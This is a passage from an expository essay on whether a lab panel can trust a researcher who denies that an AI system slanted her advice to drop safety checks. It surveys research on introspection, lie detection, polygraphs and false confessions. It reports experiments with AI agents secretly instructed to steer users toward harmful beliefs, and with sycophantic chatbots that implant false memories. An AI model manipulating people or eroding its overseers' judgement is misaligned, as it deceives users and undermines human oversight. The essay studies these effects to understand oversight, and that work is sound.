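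Nisbett and Wilson argued that people explain their choices by consulting their general ideas about what causes what. A shopper knows that people choose stockings for their quality, so she concludes that she did. An outsider who had never seen the stockings would have made the same guess. On this account, a person's explanation is right when the real cause is one that people expect, and wrong when it is something like position in a row. Few people would expect the order of an assistant's suggestions to change their minds, so they could easily overlook its effect.

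The Swedish researchers Petter Johansson and Lars Hall showed people two photographs of faces, asked which was more attractive, and then used sleight of hand to give them the one they had rejected. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. In the other cases, they explained, often in detail, why they preferred a face they had just turned down. Johansson and Hall called this choice blindness.

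Wu applied the method to the work of human raters in AI training, who compare two answers and pick the better one. Fifty people recruited online each made a series of choices and then explained them. Four times per person, the page asking for an explanation presented the rejected answer as their choice. Participants detected 9% of these swaps. One participant had chosen an answer that linked the name Lucifer to the planet Venus as a bright morning "star". When shown the rejected answer, which stated that Lucifer is itself a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

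This was a small experiment, and its conditions made the swap easy to miss. The texts were unfamiliar, the participants had little reason to care which was better, and they could no longer see the two side by side. Wu also reports that people detected between a third and a half of the swaps involving their own moral or political attitudes. A researcher who has argued in meetings for keeping the checks would presumably notice if somebody handed her a memo in her name arguing for dropping them.

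However, her view is more likely to have moved gradually, with no single swap to notice. Choice blindness is relevant to her case mainly because participants who missed a swap went on to give fluent reasons for a position they had never taken. Wu found that these explanations were no different in length or timing from genuine ones. If the researcher gives the panel a full and confident account of why fewer checks are enough, the panel can use it to judge whether her argument is good, but it's weak evidence that the argument is what changed her mind.

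The invented reasons can also influence the person who gives them. Wu cites experiments in which people whose political answers had been secretly reversed later changed how they intended to vote. Asking the researcher to defend her advice may therefore make her more attached to it.

### Forgetting whose idea it was

Even someone with perfect insight into her reasoning would need to remember where the ideas in it came from. Psychologists distinguish between remembering a thing and remembering its source, and memory for the source is more fragile. People rarely store a record of where they got an idea. They infer it from clues, such as whether they can recall the effort of thinking of it or the page on which they read it. When the clues are weak, they tend to go by how easily the idea comes to mind, and an idea that comes easily feels like their own.

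In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) tested this with 184 people. Each proposed five solutions to each of eight problems, such as plastic waste in the ocean, and then wrote a sentence about every solution. A chatbot helped with half of the ideas and half of the sentences, so that participants had help with the idea only, the sentence only, both or neither. About a week later, the researchers showed them the 40 solutions again, mixed with 20 they had never worked on, and asked where each idea and sentence had come from.

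People were best at identifying an idea's source when they had done everything themselves. When the idea came from work with the chatbot but they wrote the sentence alone, their odds of identifying the source correctly were 95% lower. When the idea was their own but they wrote the sentence with the chatbot, the odds were 86% lower. If somebody gets 19 answers right for every one wrong, cutting the odds by 95% leaves roughly as many right as wrong, which is about what guessing would achieve. Using the chatbot for both steps caused less confusion than using it for only one.

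Participants also overestimated their own accuracy by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences.

The mixture that confused people most is an ordinary way of working. The researcher takes a suggestion from the system, thinks about it, and writes it up in her own words. By the time the panel meets, she may remember the writing better than the suggestion. If she then tries to recall occasions when the system changed her mind, she will miss this one because she remembers the idea as her own. People can also credit the AI with ideas they thought of themselves, so she could confess to an influence that never happened.

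The experiment lasted a week, and participants had little reason to remember the ideas, which were only a few words long. A trusted person may well recall a finding that she spent a month on. But the smaller assumptions behind an estimate, such as which failures to count as serious, are more like the participants' ideas, and there are many more of them than there are findings.

### What telling people can do

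An AI can slant people's thinking even when they have been told that it might. In the second autocomplete experiment, the researchers warned some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards, but neither measure reduced the change in opinion. "We told people before, and after, to be careful", Mor Naaman, a senior member of the team, said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

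*How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) points to one possible reason. Writers in that study endorsed AI-assisted versions of their paragraphs as reflecting their views, although they objected to many of the distortions the AI tended to introduce. The researchers wondered whether the writers were unaware of these distortions, so they told some of them, for example, that AI tends to make political opinions look more extreme. The writers edited the AI's text no more often than before, and they were no less likely to prefer it to their own. Perhaps they considered a clearer paragraph worth some distortion, in which case more information about the distortion would not necessarily change their choice.

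Warnings sometimes work. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (2026), participants sorted tissue samples with advice from an AI that was consistently wrong about one type, then sorted more without it. A warning made them less likely to repeat the AI's mistake on their own. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026) reports that a chatbot arguing against economic misconceptions persuaded people less when they thought it was politically biased. In both cases, people could see the recommendation or argument they were supposed to be wary of. It is harder to be wary of an autocomplete suggestion that appears while someone is still composing her thoughts.

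Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tried giving people much more specific information during the conversation itself. They had 488 people ask an AI agent for advice on a subject they were unsure about. The agent had secret instructions to steer them towards a harmful belief, for instance by nudging someone who asked about managing money towards risky decisions. About half the participants used an ordinary chat window. The rest used an interface called DISARM, which interrupted after the agent's third reply to warn that the agent might be manipulative. From then on, it tagged each reply that used a manipulative tactic, and participants could open a tag to see the phrase, how it might be influencing them and which hidden aim it served.

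Without the interface, people moved 15.3 points on a 100-point scale towards the belief the agent was promoting, compared with 3.3 points with it. Some of that difference may come from people wanting to look resistant once the experimenters had told them about the manipulation, but it is large, especially compared with the warnings, which failed. Smith and colleagues tested the whole interface together, so they can't say whether the timing, the explanations or the repetition reduced the shift.

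Two smaller results from the experiment count against relying on the influenced person's impressions. People in both groups became about 11 points more confident in their belief, so those the agent had moved a long way felt no less sure than the others. Even without the interface, participants on average rated the advice as slightly biased, at 4.3 on a scale of 1 to 7, but they still changed their beliefs, so suspecting a bias did not mean they corrected for it.

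The laboratory could not easily install such an interface. DISARM took its tags for manipulative replies from the tactics that the experimenters had the agent plan before each reply. When two of the researchers tried to label 100 replies from the text alone, they agreed only moderately with each other, and an AI classifier hardly agreed with them. Developers who do not know whether a system has a hidden aim will not have a reliable list of its tactics. The interface also worked while influence was under way, in a single session, whereas the panel meets the researcher after her six months are over. The closest comparison in these experiments is the explanation given after the essay, which changed nothing.

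### Jurors who say they can be fair

Courts have long asked a version of the panel's question. Before a criminal trial in the United States, the judge and often the lawyers question prospective jurors, partly to learn what they have heard about the case and whether they can set it aside. A juror who has read that the defendant confessed may still serve if she convinces the judge that she will decide the case on the evidence.

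The Supreme Court addressed the weakness of jurors' assurances of impartiality in *Irvin v. Dowd* in 1961. Newspapers and broadcasters in Indiana had reported that Leslie Irvin had confessed to six murders. Eight of the 12 jurors said before the trial that they thought he was guilty, but all 12 said they could be impartial. The court overturned his conviction without accusing anyone of lying. "No doubt each juror was sincere when he said that he would be fair", it wrote, but it suggested that people often make such a declaration because they have to answer in front of their neighbours.

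Psychologists have since tested such declarations with mock juries and surveys. Stanley Sue, Ronald Smith and Renee Pedroza reported in 1975 that people who had read damaging publicity and said they could judge the case fairly were still more likely to convict than people who had read something harmless. In 1991 Gary Moran and Brian Cutler surveyed potential jurors about real cases. Those who knew more about a case tended to think the defendant more culpable, but were about as likely as others to say they could be impartial. In 2007 Christine Ruva and colleagues found that mock jurors sometimes remembered details from news stories as evidence they had heard at the trial, a memory problem like the one with chatbots.

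Publicity has a modest effect on verdicts. In 1999, Nancy Steblay and colleagues combined 44 tests with 5,755 participants and found an average correlation of 0.16 between exposure to negative publicity and judging the defendant guilty. Many jurors who had read the news must therefore have been right when they said it would not change their verdict.

Courts still question jurors about bias. In 2010 the Supreme Court rejected a claim by Jeffrey Skilling, former chief executive of Enron, that he could not get a fair trial in Houston, where the energy company's collapse had hurt many people. The trial judge had used a 77-question questionnaire and then interviewed prospective jurors one by one. The majority also noted that the jury had acquitted Skilling on nine counts, which was unlikely if the jurors had been set on punishing him. So the Court treated the jurors' assurances as one piece of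 evidence, alongside what they knew and did.

A trial judge has two advantages over the laboratory's panel. She can read the newspaper coverage and see which beliefs it promoted, while there may be nobody who knows how a system's output is slanted. When in doubt, she can also replace a juror or move the trial to another town, but the panel may have only one person who knows the system well enough to advise on it.

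### When a denial may be correct

None of this means the researcher's "no" is false. In the autocomplete experiments, the experimenters knew that the assistant had influenced the group, but most members said it hadn't influenced them. The results don't prove that most of them were wrong.

A few people may account for the whole average change, as in the imagined trial of laboratory researchers. If only a quarter of the participants moved, by two points each, the other three-quarters could truthfully deny being influenced. In the 2023 experiment, the favourable assistant raised the share of people who thought social media good for society by ten percentage points. Changing the answers of ten people in every 100 would have been enough to produce that rise, and more than ten in every 100 said the assistant had inspired or changed their argument.

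The people who admitted influence are very unlikely to be exactly the ones who had changed, as the participant who denied influence after building on two of the assistant's sentences suggests. A more direct test would compare how far people who denied influence moved from a recorded baseline with how far people who wrote alone moved. If those who denied it had moved as far as everybody else in their group, their denials would carry no information. If they had hardly moved, people would know themselves better than the group figures suggest. This comparison would need some care, because people who deny influence may be more stubborn to start with.

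The questions were also imprecise. Jakesch and colleagues asked whether the suggestions were "reasonable and balanced", which combines two questions, since a one-sided argument can be reasonable. They asked whether the assistant "inspired or changed" the participant's thinking and argument, and a person who used it to spell out what she already thought might answer either way. A participant who accepted a good argument for standardised tests may have denied that the AI influenced her because, like the laboratory's researcher, she took the question to be about manipulation.

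Wu's experiment shows how much the method of asking can matter, because counting only the participants who objected to a swap when it happened would understate how aware people were. Only 11 of the 50 objected at the time, but nine others described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. Some explanations people gave after missing a swap also fitted their original answer better than the substituted one, as if part of the original choice had survived.

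K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, who were critics of Nisbett and Wilson, argued in 1980 that people report fairly accurately on what they were attending to during a task, especially if asked at the time or soon afterwards. People make mistakes when asked about causes, which they never observed, or about events they no longer remember well. The interviews by Bhat and colleagues fit this distinction. With a recording in front of them, several participants could say when a suggestion had changed the direction of their thinking, and some acknowledged that their position had changed.

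This gives the panel some reason to change its questions. To say whether the system has affected her judgement, the researcher would have to trace causes over six months. She is better placed to say which logs she opened last week, or who first proposed leaving a certain kind of failure out of the count, although she may misremember who proposed it. Her answers would describe what she did, and the panel would have to work out for itself what difference the system had made.

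## What interviewers and lie detectors can read in an answer

Even if the panel asks only what the researcher did and saw, it has to decide whether to believe her. If she says she opened the raw logs every week, that may be true, or she may be saying it because she knows she should have. Many people think they can tell the difference by watching and listening, and psychologists have tested that ability hundreds of times.

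### Judging by eye and ear

In the usual experiment, some people lie, others tell the truth, and strangers without equipment or training try to tell which is which. About half of the statements are lies, so guessing would be right about half the time. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined 206 reports of such experiments, in which 24,483 people judged statements by 4,435 others. The judges were right 54% of the time.

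The judges tended to believe what they heard, accepting 61% of the true statements but catching only 47% of the lies. Faced with 100 liars and 100 truthful people, such judges would disbelieve 47 of the liars and 39 of the truthful people. The panel would therefore learn little from its own impression of whether the researcher was lying.

Colleagues may be especially inclined to believe the researcher. In the experiments, people found speakers more truthful when talking with them than when only watching. Having seen a speaker before raised judges' accuracy from about 52% to 56%, but judges also seemed to give familiar speakers the benefit of the doubt. Seeing the researcher's face would add almost nothing to hearing or reading her words. Judges who watched without sound did little better than chance, and those who read a transcript did about as well as those who watched and listened.

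In 19 of the studies, people whose work exposes them to lies, such as police officers, judges, psychiatrists and auditors, were no more accurate than people without such experience who judged the same statements. Bond and DePaulo later looked for individuals who were unusually good at detecting lies. Science News' *Lie defectives* reports that the best scores, about 75%, were no higher than luck would have produced among so many people guessing.

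Bond and DePaulo found that accuracy in detecting lies stayed within a few points of 50% even when the stakes were high. This weakens critics' objection that a student lying about a film has less to lose than a spy or a murderer, and so shows fewer signs of lying. Speakers who badly wanted to be believed looked more deceptive whether or not they were lying. A researcher who fears for her job might therefore look deceptive while telling the truth.

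### Signs that mean little

People around the world expect liars to avoid eye contact, shift about and seem nervous. According to *I Told You So!*, a study of what people believe about lying, an earlier review of 158 possible signs of deception found that nearly three-quarters were unrelated to lying, and most of the rest were only weakly related to it. Some results contradict each other. *Mining Bodily Cues to Deception* cites one experiment in which people moved their legs less when they lied and others in which they moved them more. A liar who knows that fidgeting looks bad may sit unnaturally still.

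Judges might do badly because they look for the wrong signs, or because there are few good signs to find. Maria Hartwig and Charles Bond compared these explanations in *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) and concluded that the main cause was the shortage of good signs. They also found that people strongly associate deception with seeming incompetent, so an honest researcher who hesitates over a hard question about her own mind could be mistaken for a liar.

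Timothy Levine, a communication researcher, thinks accuracy is slightly above chance because a few people are terrible liars. Suppose eight people in every 100 always gave away whether they were lying, and observers could only guess about the other 92. The observers would be right about the eight and about half of the 92, or 54 in total. Levine argues that most people lie fairly well and that how honest they look is unrelated to whether they are telling the truth. Some are believable whatever they say, and others arouse suspicion even when they tell the truth. The panel noted that its researcher seemed sincere, but she may seem that way even when she is lying.

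### Holding back the evidence

Because a person's manner is a poor guide to whether she is lying, several interviewing methods concentrate on what she says. One of them, the strategic use of evidence, depends on the interviewer having evidence that she doesn't know he has. If he reveals it at the start, a liar can fit her story around it.

Suppose access records show that the researcher opened the raw logs only twice in her last three months with the system. The interviewer doesn't mention this and asks her to describe how she checked the system's reports. He then asks how often she went back to the logs, giving her a chance to explain the records before she knows about them. He shows her the records only after she has answered. A truthful person will usually mention that she rarely opened the logs, or at least not contradict it, while a person with something to hide tends to avoid or deny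 it and then has to change her story.

The method measures how well her account fits an independent record before and after she sees that record. It assumes the record exists and that she knows the truth about what it covers. If she sincerely but wrongly remembers checking the logs every week, her account will conflict with the records just as a lie would. Science Focus' *How to actually catch a liar* notes that it is often very difficult to tell an intentional fabrication from an unintentional one or from a false memory.

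*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports that people using methods like this one can detect deception with around 70% accuracy. That is well above unaided judgement, but the paper also says that people often consider it too low for sensitive decisions.

In the researcher's case, the method is also limited to testing particular facts. The panel can hold back an access log because the log records something she did. But the panel has no record of when her judgement changed or what she would have advised without the system, so it has no evidence to hold back on the question it most wants to answer.

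### Making the interview harder

Another approach is based on the idea that lying takes more mental effort than telling the truth. A liar has to invent a story, keep it consistent, suppress what really happened and watch how she comes across. An interviewer can make this harder by asking her to tell the story backwards, do a second task while she talks, or answer questions she could not have rehearsed. He then listens for thin detail and contradictions, which are more useful signs of lying than fidgeting, though still far from reliable.

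*A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier analysis in which this approach was 71% accurate, compared with 56% for standard interviews. A simpler technique counts the details that someone could check, on the theory that honest people offer them and liars avoid them. Alone, this count is about 60% accurate.

Some critics dispute the idea that lying is harder than telling the truth. A rehearsed lie can take less effort than a scrupulously accurate statement. Bond and DePaulo found that judges had more trouble telling lies from truths when speakers had time to prepare, and the researcher would have had weeks to think about her answer.

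An honest account can also be hard to give. Anyone asked to trace six months of small changes in her own thinking, in reverse order, would hesitate and contradict herself. But a researcher who wrongly believes that she reached her view through her own tests doesn't have to invent a story or suppress the truth, so her explanation could sound as fluent as a true one, as happened in the choice-blindness experiments.

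### Testing for recognition

The concealed information test is designed to show whether a person recognises something. If a murder victim wore a red dress and the police kept the colour secret, the examiner asks whether the dress was red, yellow or blue and records the suspect's bodily reaction to each. People respond more strongly to things that have meaning for them, which *Influence of Stimulus Layout and Social Presence on Deception-Related Eye Movements* describes as the orienting response. A suspect who was never at the scene should react to all the colours alike, but one who reacts most strongly to the true detail over a series of such questions probably knows more than he admits. Other versions of the test use words or pictures and record behaviour as well.

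Scientists think better of the concealed information test than of the more common polygraph format. *A Review of The Polygraph* cites two surveys in which 77% and 72% of the scientists who responded thought the test rested on sound psychological principles. In theory, the test doesn't depend on guilt or fear, since a calm liar should still recognise the dress.

But the test needs a secret that only someone involved would know. The researcher's work with the system is no secret, and she would recognise its phrases because she read them at work. The test might help if she denied having seen a particular memo and had not learned its contents some other way. Even then, a strong reaction to its wording would suggest only that she had seen the memo, and she might have read it and rejected all of it.

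If the researcher did not react, that would not rule out influence either, because they could have absorbed an assumption from the system and forgotten the sentence that contained it.

### What a polygraph compares

A polygraph records bodily signs such as breathing, blood pressure and the electrical conductance of the skin, which rises with sweating. It does not measure lying. People differ too much for any particular level of sweating to indicate a lie, so the examiner compares a person's reactions to different questions.

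In the comparison question format, the examiner first interviews the person to prepare her and settle the wording of the questions. Some questions are about the matter under investigation. Others, called comparison questions, are meant to make even an innocent person uncomfortable, such as whether, before she was 18, she ever stole from someone who trusted her. The examiner assumes that most people will deny this, and that the denial will be untrue or will at least worry them. He then asks both kinds of question while the instrument records. He takes a stronger reaction to the questions about the matter itself as a sign of deception, and an equal or stronger reaction to the comparison questions as a sign of honesty.

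This only works if lying about the matter produces a different mental state from lying about a childhood theft, if that state reliably changes the body, and if nothing else causes the same changes. But an innocent person who fears a false accusation could also react strongly to the important question. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) found the theory behind the test quite weak. The Council, which advised the US government on science, studied polygraphs because the Department of Energy wanted to know whether they could identify security risks among its laboratory staff.

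Most of the usable evidence came from investigations of specific incidents, often mock crimes staged for an experiment. The National Research Council concluded that polygraph tests in such cases could distinguish lies from truth "at rates well above chance, though well below perfection", at least among people not trained to defeat them. It declined to give a precise figure and thought the studies overestimated the tests' accuracy in practice.

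The Council did not extend this qualified approval to screening. An examiner screening employees has no known event to ask about, so he must ask general questions, such as whether they have ever engaged in sabotage. Two people with the same minor lapse may disagree about whether the question covers it, and react differently. It is also much harder to find out afterwards whether a "no" was true, so the test's accuracy is difficult to measure. The Council concluded that accuracy was almost certainly lower in screening than in specific investigations.

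The question "Has the system influenced your advice?" is even vaguer than one about sabotage. An honest researcher might react strongly to it because she has learned a lot from the system and is unsure whether that counts as influence. She might react even more strongly if she has worried about whether it misled her.

The Council also had a statistical objection. When few employees are guilty, a test sensitive enough to catch most of them will flag many more who are innocent, which the Council illustrated with an imagined workforce of 10,000. The committee's chair, the statistician Stephen Fienberg, said that "National security is too important to be left to such a blunt instrument" in the National Academies' news release announcing the findings, *Polygraph Testing Too Flawed for Security Screening* (2002).

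People might also learn to control the reactions that a polygraph records. The Council found enough evidence to take this seriously, particularly for spies with time and support to prepare, but little evidence on how reliably examiners could detect it.

Supporters of the polygraph now claim it is at least 90% accurate and sometimes cite the Council in support. William Iacono and Gershon Ben-Shakhar reviewed the later research in *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* (2019) and rejected the idea that the Council's findings support this claim. They found that the quality of the research had changed little and that the Council's main conclusions still stood. The test does better than chance, but nobody knows its error rate.

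Polygraph examinations sometimes produce confessions, which is partly why agencies value them. The Council treated this separately from accuracy, since a person who believes a machine can detect her lies may confess even if the machine does nothing. It found no evidence that people confess more readily when examined with a real polygraph than with an inert box they believe is one. A researcher who doesn't know that the system has influenced her has nothing to confess, although pressure can also produce false confessions.

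### Software that judges words

Automated lie detection replaces the examiner's impressions with a trained program. The developer collects statements already labelled true or false, converts each into numbers, and trains the program to find patterns that separate the two groups. The numbers may count certain kinds of words or represent the meaning of the whole text. The program can then classify a new statement. This works only if lies are worded differently from truths and the difference found in the training examples also holds for the new statement.

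Loconte and colleagues reviewed 25 years of this work and combined the results of 3,653 models. They estimated an average accuracy of 74.4% when half of the statements were lies. People who score statements by hand with a structured checklist reach about 70%, close to the 71% for interviews that raise mental effort. Loconte and colleagues suspect that these different approaches share the same limit of 70% to 75%. Large language models did slightly worse than older statistical methods, perhaps because researchers mostly asked them for a verdict without training them for the task.

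Accuracy is likely to be lower in the panel's interview room, for several reasons. About two in five of the reports dealt with fake reviews, and only about one in eight used statements that somebody could fully verify as true or false. One popular dataset takes its genuine hotel reviews from a travel website and its fake ones from paid online workers, so a program might succeed by telling the two sources apart. After adjusting for other differences between studies, Loconte and colleagues estimated accuracy at about 80% for material from online experiments but only 62% for material from in-person experiments. Accuracy also fell when researchers tested a program on a different set of statements, and in some studies it fell to chance when the subject changed.

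The panel could skip the training and ask a general-purpose chatbot whether the transcript sounds truthful. In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, Markowitz and Levine (2026) tested four language models on 700 statements, including court testimony and interviews with students who denied cheating on a quiz. They instructed the models in seven theories of deception, one at a time, and in half of the tests also gave them passages from the main works on each theory. The models made 39,200 judgements and got 54.6% right, almost exactly the human average. The passages made no difference to accuracy.

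The choice of theory affected how suspicious the models were much more than how accurate they were. They judged 88% of the statements truthful when given a theory that people are honest by default, but only 32% when given one that treats a lack of checkable details as a warning sign. The most and least accurate theories were just eight percentage points apart. Markowitz and Levine say that a theory gave the models a rule for judging statements when they had no useful information. A panel could therefore get a reassuring or an alarming verdict on the same transcript by changing the instructions, and neither verdict would be much more accurate than a coin toss.

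Newer models may do better, but gains in general ability have not helped much so far. *Reasoning Isn’t Enough* (2025) found that reasoning models were less inclined than other models to believe everything, but more inclined than people. Several advanced models judged truths well but lies poorly. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) reports no notable improvement in accuracy from larger models, and suggests that language models may judge a claim by its plausibility instead of its writer's intent. A competent researcher's claim that she kept her independence while working with an AI would be plausible whether or not it was true. The panel would also need to use a different model from the one she had worked with.

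### When there is no lie to find

All these methods are based on the same idea of what a liar is. Loconte and colleagues use a standard definition of deception, in which a person deliberately tries to convince somebody of what "the liar knows to be false". The methods rely on the consequences of that knowledge. A liar has to avoid evidence she knows about, keep a true and a false story apart, hide that she recognises something, or control her fear of discovery. In each case, what she says differs from what she believes or recognises.

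A sincerely mistaken researcher believes her own account, so she can tell it backwards as well as anyone else who believes their story. She has no more reason to fear the question than an uninfluenced colleague.

Suppose an AI has damaged the judgement of 100 people. Of these, 20 know it and lie about it, while the other 80 have no idea. Another 100 people have worked with the same system without harm. A method flags 70% of people who are lying and wrongly flags 30% of people who are sincere.

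| Group | People | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Influenced and lying | 20 | 14 |
| Influenced and unaware | 80 | 24 |
| **All influenced people** | **100** | **38** |
| **Not influenced** | **100** | **30** |

The method detects lies about as well as the better techniques, yet it flags influenced people only slightly more often than uninfluenced people. The 24 unaware people it flags don't count as a success, because it flags them for the same irrelevant reasons it flags uninfluenced people. A perfect lie detector would flag only the 20 liars, which would make a flag very informative, but it would still clear 80 of the 100 people whose judgement the AI had damaged. The split between liars and unaware people is a guess, since nobody has measured it for trusted people, but the writing-assistant experiments suggest that people can easily fail to notice an AI's influence.

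In intermediate cases, a researcher may half suspect that the AI has changed her but prefer not to think about it, and a skilled interviewer might notice her unease. But a conscientious colleague whose judgement is fine might feel just as uneasy, and if she sincerely but wrongly said she had been influenced, a lie detector result would seem to confirm it.

The Council warned that people who trust the polygraph too much may relax other precautions once an employee has passed. The same could happen here if the panel wrote "no sign of deception" in the file and a busy manager took it to mean the researcher's advice was sound.

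### Questions that can be checked

People describing how they discovered a real lie rarely mention the liar's behaviour at the time. Bond and DePaulo note that they usually found out days, weeks or months later, from physical evidence or from somebody else. An interview is a good way to get claims that the panel can check against physical evidence or with other people.

The researcher can say which systems she used and when she began. She can name the colleagues who sent her summaries, and the panel can ask them whether an AI wrote any of those summaries, which may reveal exposure she didn't know about. She can also say when she first thought that fewer checks would be enough, whom she told, and which results she had seen by then. She won't remember everything, but the panel can use her answers to decide where to look.

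Contradictions between her answers and the records are useful even if the panel can't tell whether she is lying. Suppose she says she made up her mind in March, before she relied on the system's summaries, but an email from May shows her arguing that every check should stay. She may have invented the earlier date or misremembered it. In either case, she changed her mind after that email, and the panel can find out what she was reading at the time.

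## How questioning changes the person questioned

The panel can check the researcher's claims against emails and logs, but its questions may already have changed what she claims. In one experiment, Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed people a film of a car accident and asked how fast the cars were going. The estimates depended on whether the question used the word "hit", "bumped" or "collided". If a panel member asks the researcher when the system's summaries persuaded her, he implies that they did, and she may search her memory for such a moment and find one even if it never happened.

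### How an innocent person comes to confess

Police interrogations provide the best-documented cases of questioning that changed what people said, and sometimes what they believed. False confessions played a part in 29% of the cases in which DNA evidence cleared a convicted person between 1989 and 2020, according to the Innocence Project's *DNA Exonerations in the United States*. In a larger register that is not limited to DNA cases, 13% of the wrongly convicted people had confessed. These are shares of known wrongful convictions, so they don't show how many confessions are false.

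*Police-Induced Confessions, 2.0* (Kassin, Cleary and colleagues, 2025) describes how such confessions come about. Many American police officers learn the Reid technique, in which an investigator first interviews a suspect and looks for signs of lying, such as slouching or looking away. These signs are unreliable, so some innocent people go on to the next stage, where the investigator presumes they are guilty. The investigator accuses the suspect, cuts off denials and presents evidence, which American police may legally invent. He then suggests excuses for the crime and finally offers a choice between two versions of events in which the suspect did it, such as a cold-blooded killing and an accident.

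Police interrogations in North America last about an hour and a half on average. In 47 proven false confessions for which researchers knew the length of the interrogation, the average was more than 16 hours. Many people who confess falsely know they are innocent, but they want to sleep or go home, and they expect the truth to come out later.

A few people who are questioned come to believe the accusation. In 1973, 18-year-old Peter Reilly found his mother beaten to death. Police questioned him for hours and told him that he had failed an infallible polygraph test. Reilly said the test was giving him doubts. Hours later he said, "Well, it really looks like I did it", and later he described a vivid memory of cutting her throat. A court convicted him, but he was innocent and was soon free again.

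Experimenters have produced a mild version of this in the laboratory. In 1996, Saul Kassin and Katherine Kiechel accused students of crashing a computer by pressing a forbidden key, which none of them had pressed. When the experimenters only accused them, 48% of the students signed a confession. When another person in the room also claimed to have seen them press the key, 94% signed, and some of them believed they had done it. False evidence had the same effect in later experiments where confessing would cost participants money.

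### When the accusation is influence

Reilly's interrogators were wrong about a physical event, so other evidence could contradict them. A panel that suspects influence doesn't need to allege an event. One member might remind the researcher that she used the system every day for six months. He might add that most people in the autocomplete experiments denied being influenced although the group's views had plainly shifted, and that an influenced person would deny it just as she has. He would not have invented any of this, but if the panel treats her denial as a sign of influence, no answer she gives can count in her favour.

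Kassin and colleagues cite an observation from 1982 that people become vulnerable to this kind of false confession when they lose trust in their own memory. The research on self-knowledge gives the researcher good reasons to distrust hers. She might admit that she can't be sure, then reason that six months with a persuasive system must have had some effect. When she rereads a transcript from March, she may seem to remember that conversation changing her mind. She would then tell the panel, sincerely but wrongly, that the system had distorted her judgement.

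It is uncertain how readily this would happen. *Psychologists implant false beliefs to understand how human memory fails* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which people were more likely to believe in suggested events that were plausible, but only if they were told the event had happened once. Influence by a chatbot is plausible, but the panel would be suggesting many small influences over several months, so its plausibility may not make the researcher more likely to believe it. She is also in a much better position than most people who confess falsely to the police. She has not been locked in a room for 16 hours, and 49% of the false confessors in the DNA cases were 21 or younger when the police arrested them.

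On the other hand, admitting to some influence has far milder consequences than admitting to murder, and it can even look conscientious. The researcher might think a small concession would satisfy the panel and let everybody go back to work, and not realise that her managers will discard her advice because of it.

People also differ in how easily questions sway them. The psychologist Gisli Gudjonsson developed a test that measures how often a person accepts the false premise of a leading question, and how often she changes her answers after they are criticized. In a review of experiments and real cases, people who scored higher on suggestibility were more likely to confess falsely. An interviewer can imply criticism without meaning to. If he asks the researcher for the third time whether the system affected her, she may conclude that "no" was the wrong answer.

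The panel would probably find a false "yes" convincing. *Interview and interrogation methods and their effects on true and false confessions* (Catlin, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which prisoners recorded a true confession to their own crime and a false one to a crime the researchers had made up. Police officers were more confident than college students in telling the true confessions from the false ones, but no more accurate, and both groups did poorly.

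### Chatbots as interviewers

A laboratory with hundreds of staff to screen might use an AI to interview them, because it would ask everyone the same questions and never get tired or angry. But an AI interviewer can change people's memories. Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) found this in an experiment with 200 people, reported in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*.

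The participants watched a silent, two-and-a-half-minute security video of an armed robbery. Some then went straight to a memory test. The others first answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of them misleading. One misleading question was whether there was a security camera in front of the store where the robbers dropped off the car, although the robbers had arrived on foot. Some participants answered the questions in a written survey, some answered a chatbot that followed a script, and the rest answered a chatbot based on a language model, which the researchers had instructed to agree with their answers and reinforce them. If a participant said there was a camera, this last chatbot confirmed it, added that the footage had probably captured the robbers' vehicle, and praised the participant's attention to detail.

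| Questioning before the memory test | False memories straight afterwards (average, out of five) | False memories a week later |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| Written survey | 1.08 | 1.46 |
| Scripted chatbot | 1.34 | 1.42 |
| Chatbot that agreed and elaborated | 1.82 | 1.84 |

The agreeing chatbot's average of 1.82 means that participants adopted 36.4% of the misleading details. The scripted chatbot did not differ reliably from the written survey, so the effect seems to have come mainly from the agreement and elaboration rather than the chat format. Loftus, who worked on the study, said in The Atlantic's *Chatbots Are Primed to Warp Reality*, "When you give people feedback about their answers, you're going to affect them."

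The false memories of people who had talked to the agreeing chatbot had not faded after a week, although the gap between that group and the comparison groups had narrowed because the comparison groups made more mistakes than before. Right after the questioning, people who had talked to the agreeing chatbot were about twice as confident in their false memories as people who had faced no questions, but the two groups' confidence in true memories was no different. If the researcher remembers an episode more confidently after an interview, the panel can't assume that she remembers it more accurately.

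Some of the same researchers then tested a chatbot that mixed false statements into an ordinary discussion. In *Slip Through the Chat*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) had 180 people read an article about elections in Thailand, drug development or shoplifting in Britain. Participants then read an honest or misleading AI summary of the article, discussed it with an honest or misleading chatbot, or did neither. Afterwards, those who had talked to the misleading chatbot attributed the most false points to the article. They also remembered the fewest true ones, according to Hedrih (2026), in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*. The abstract of *Slip Through the Chat* says the misleading summary increased false memories too, but Hedrih reports that this increase was small enough to be due to chance. The experiment tested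 memory only straight afterwards, and the articles had nothing to do with the participants' own lives.

In both experiments, the researchers built the chatbot to mislead, which a laboratory would not do on purpose. But an AI interviewer may agree too readily without being instructed to. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) warns that such agreement can "manufacture certainty where there should be doubt". In that study, people tried to work out a hidden rule about numbers from examples that a chatbot supplied, and an ordinary chatbot behaved much like one instructed to confirm whatever the user already believed.

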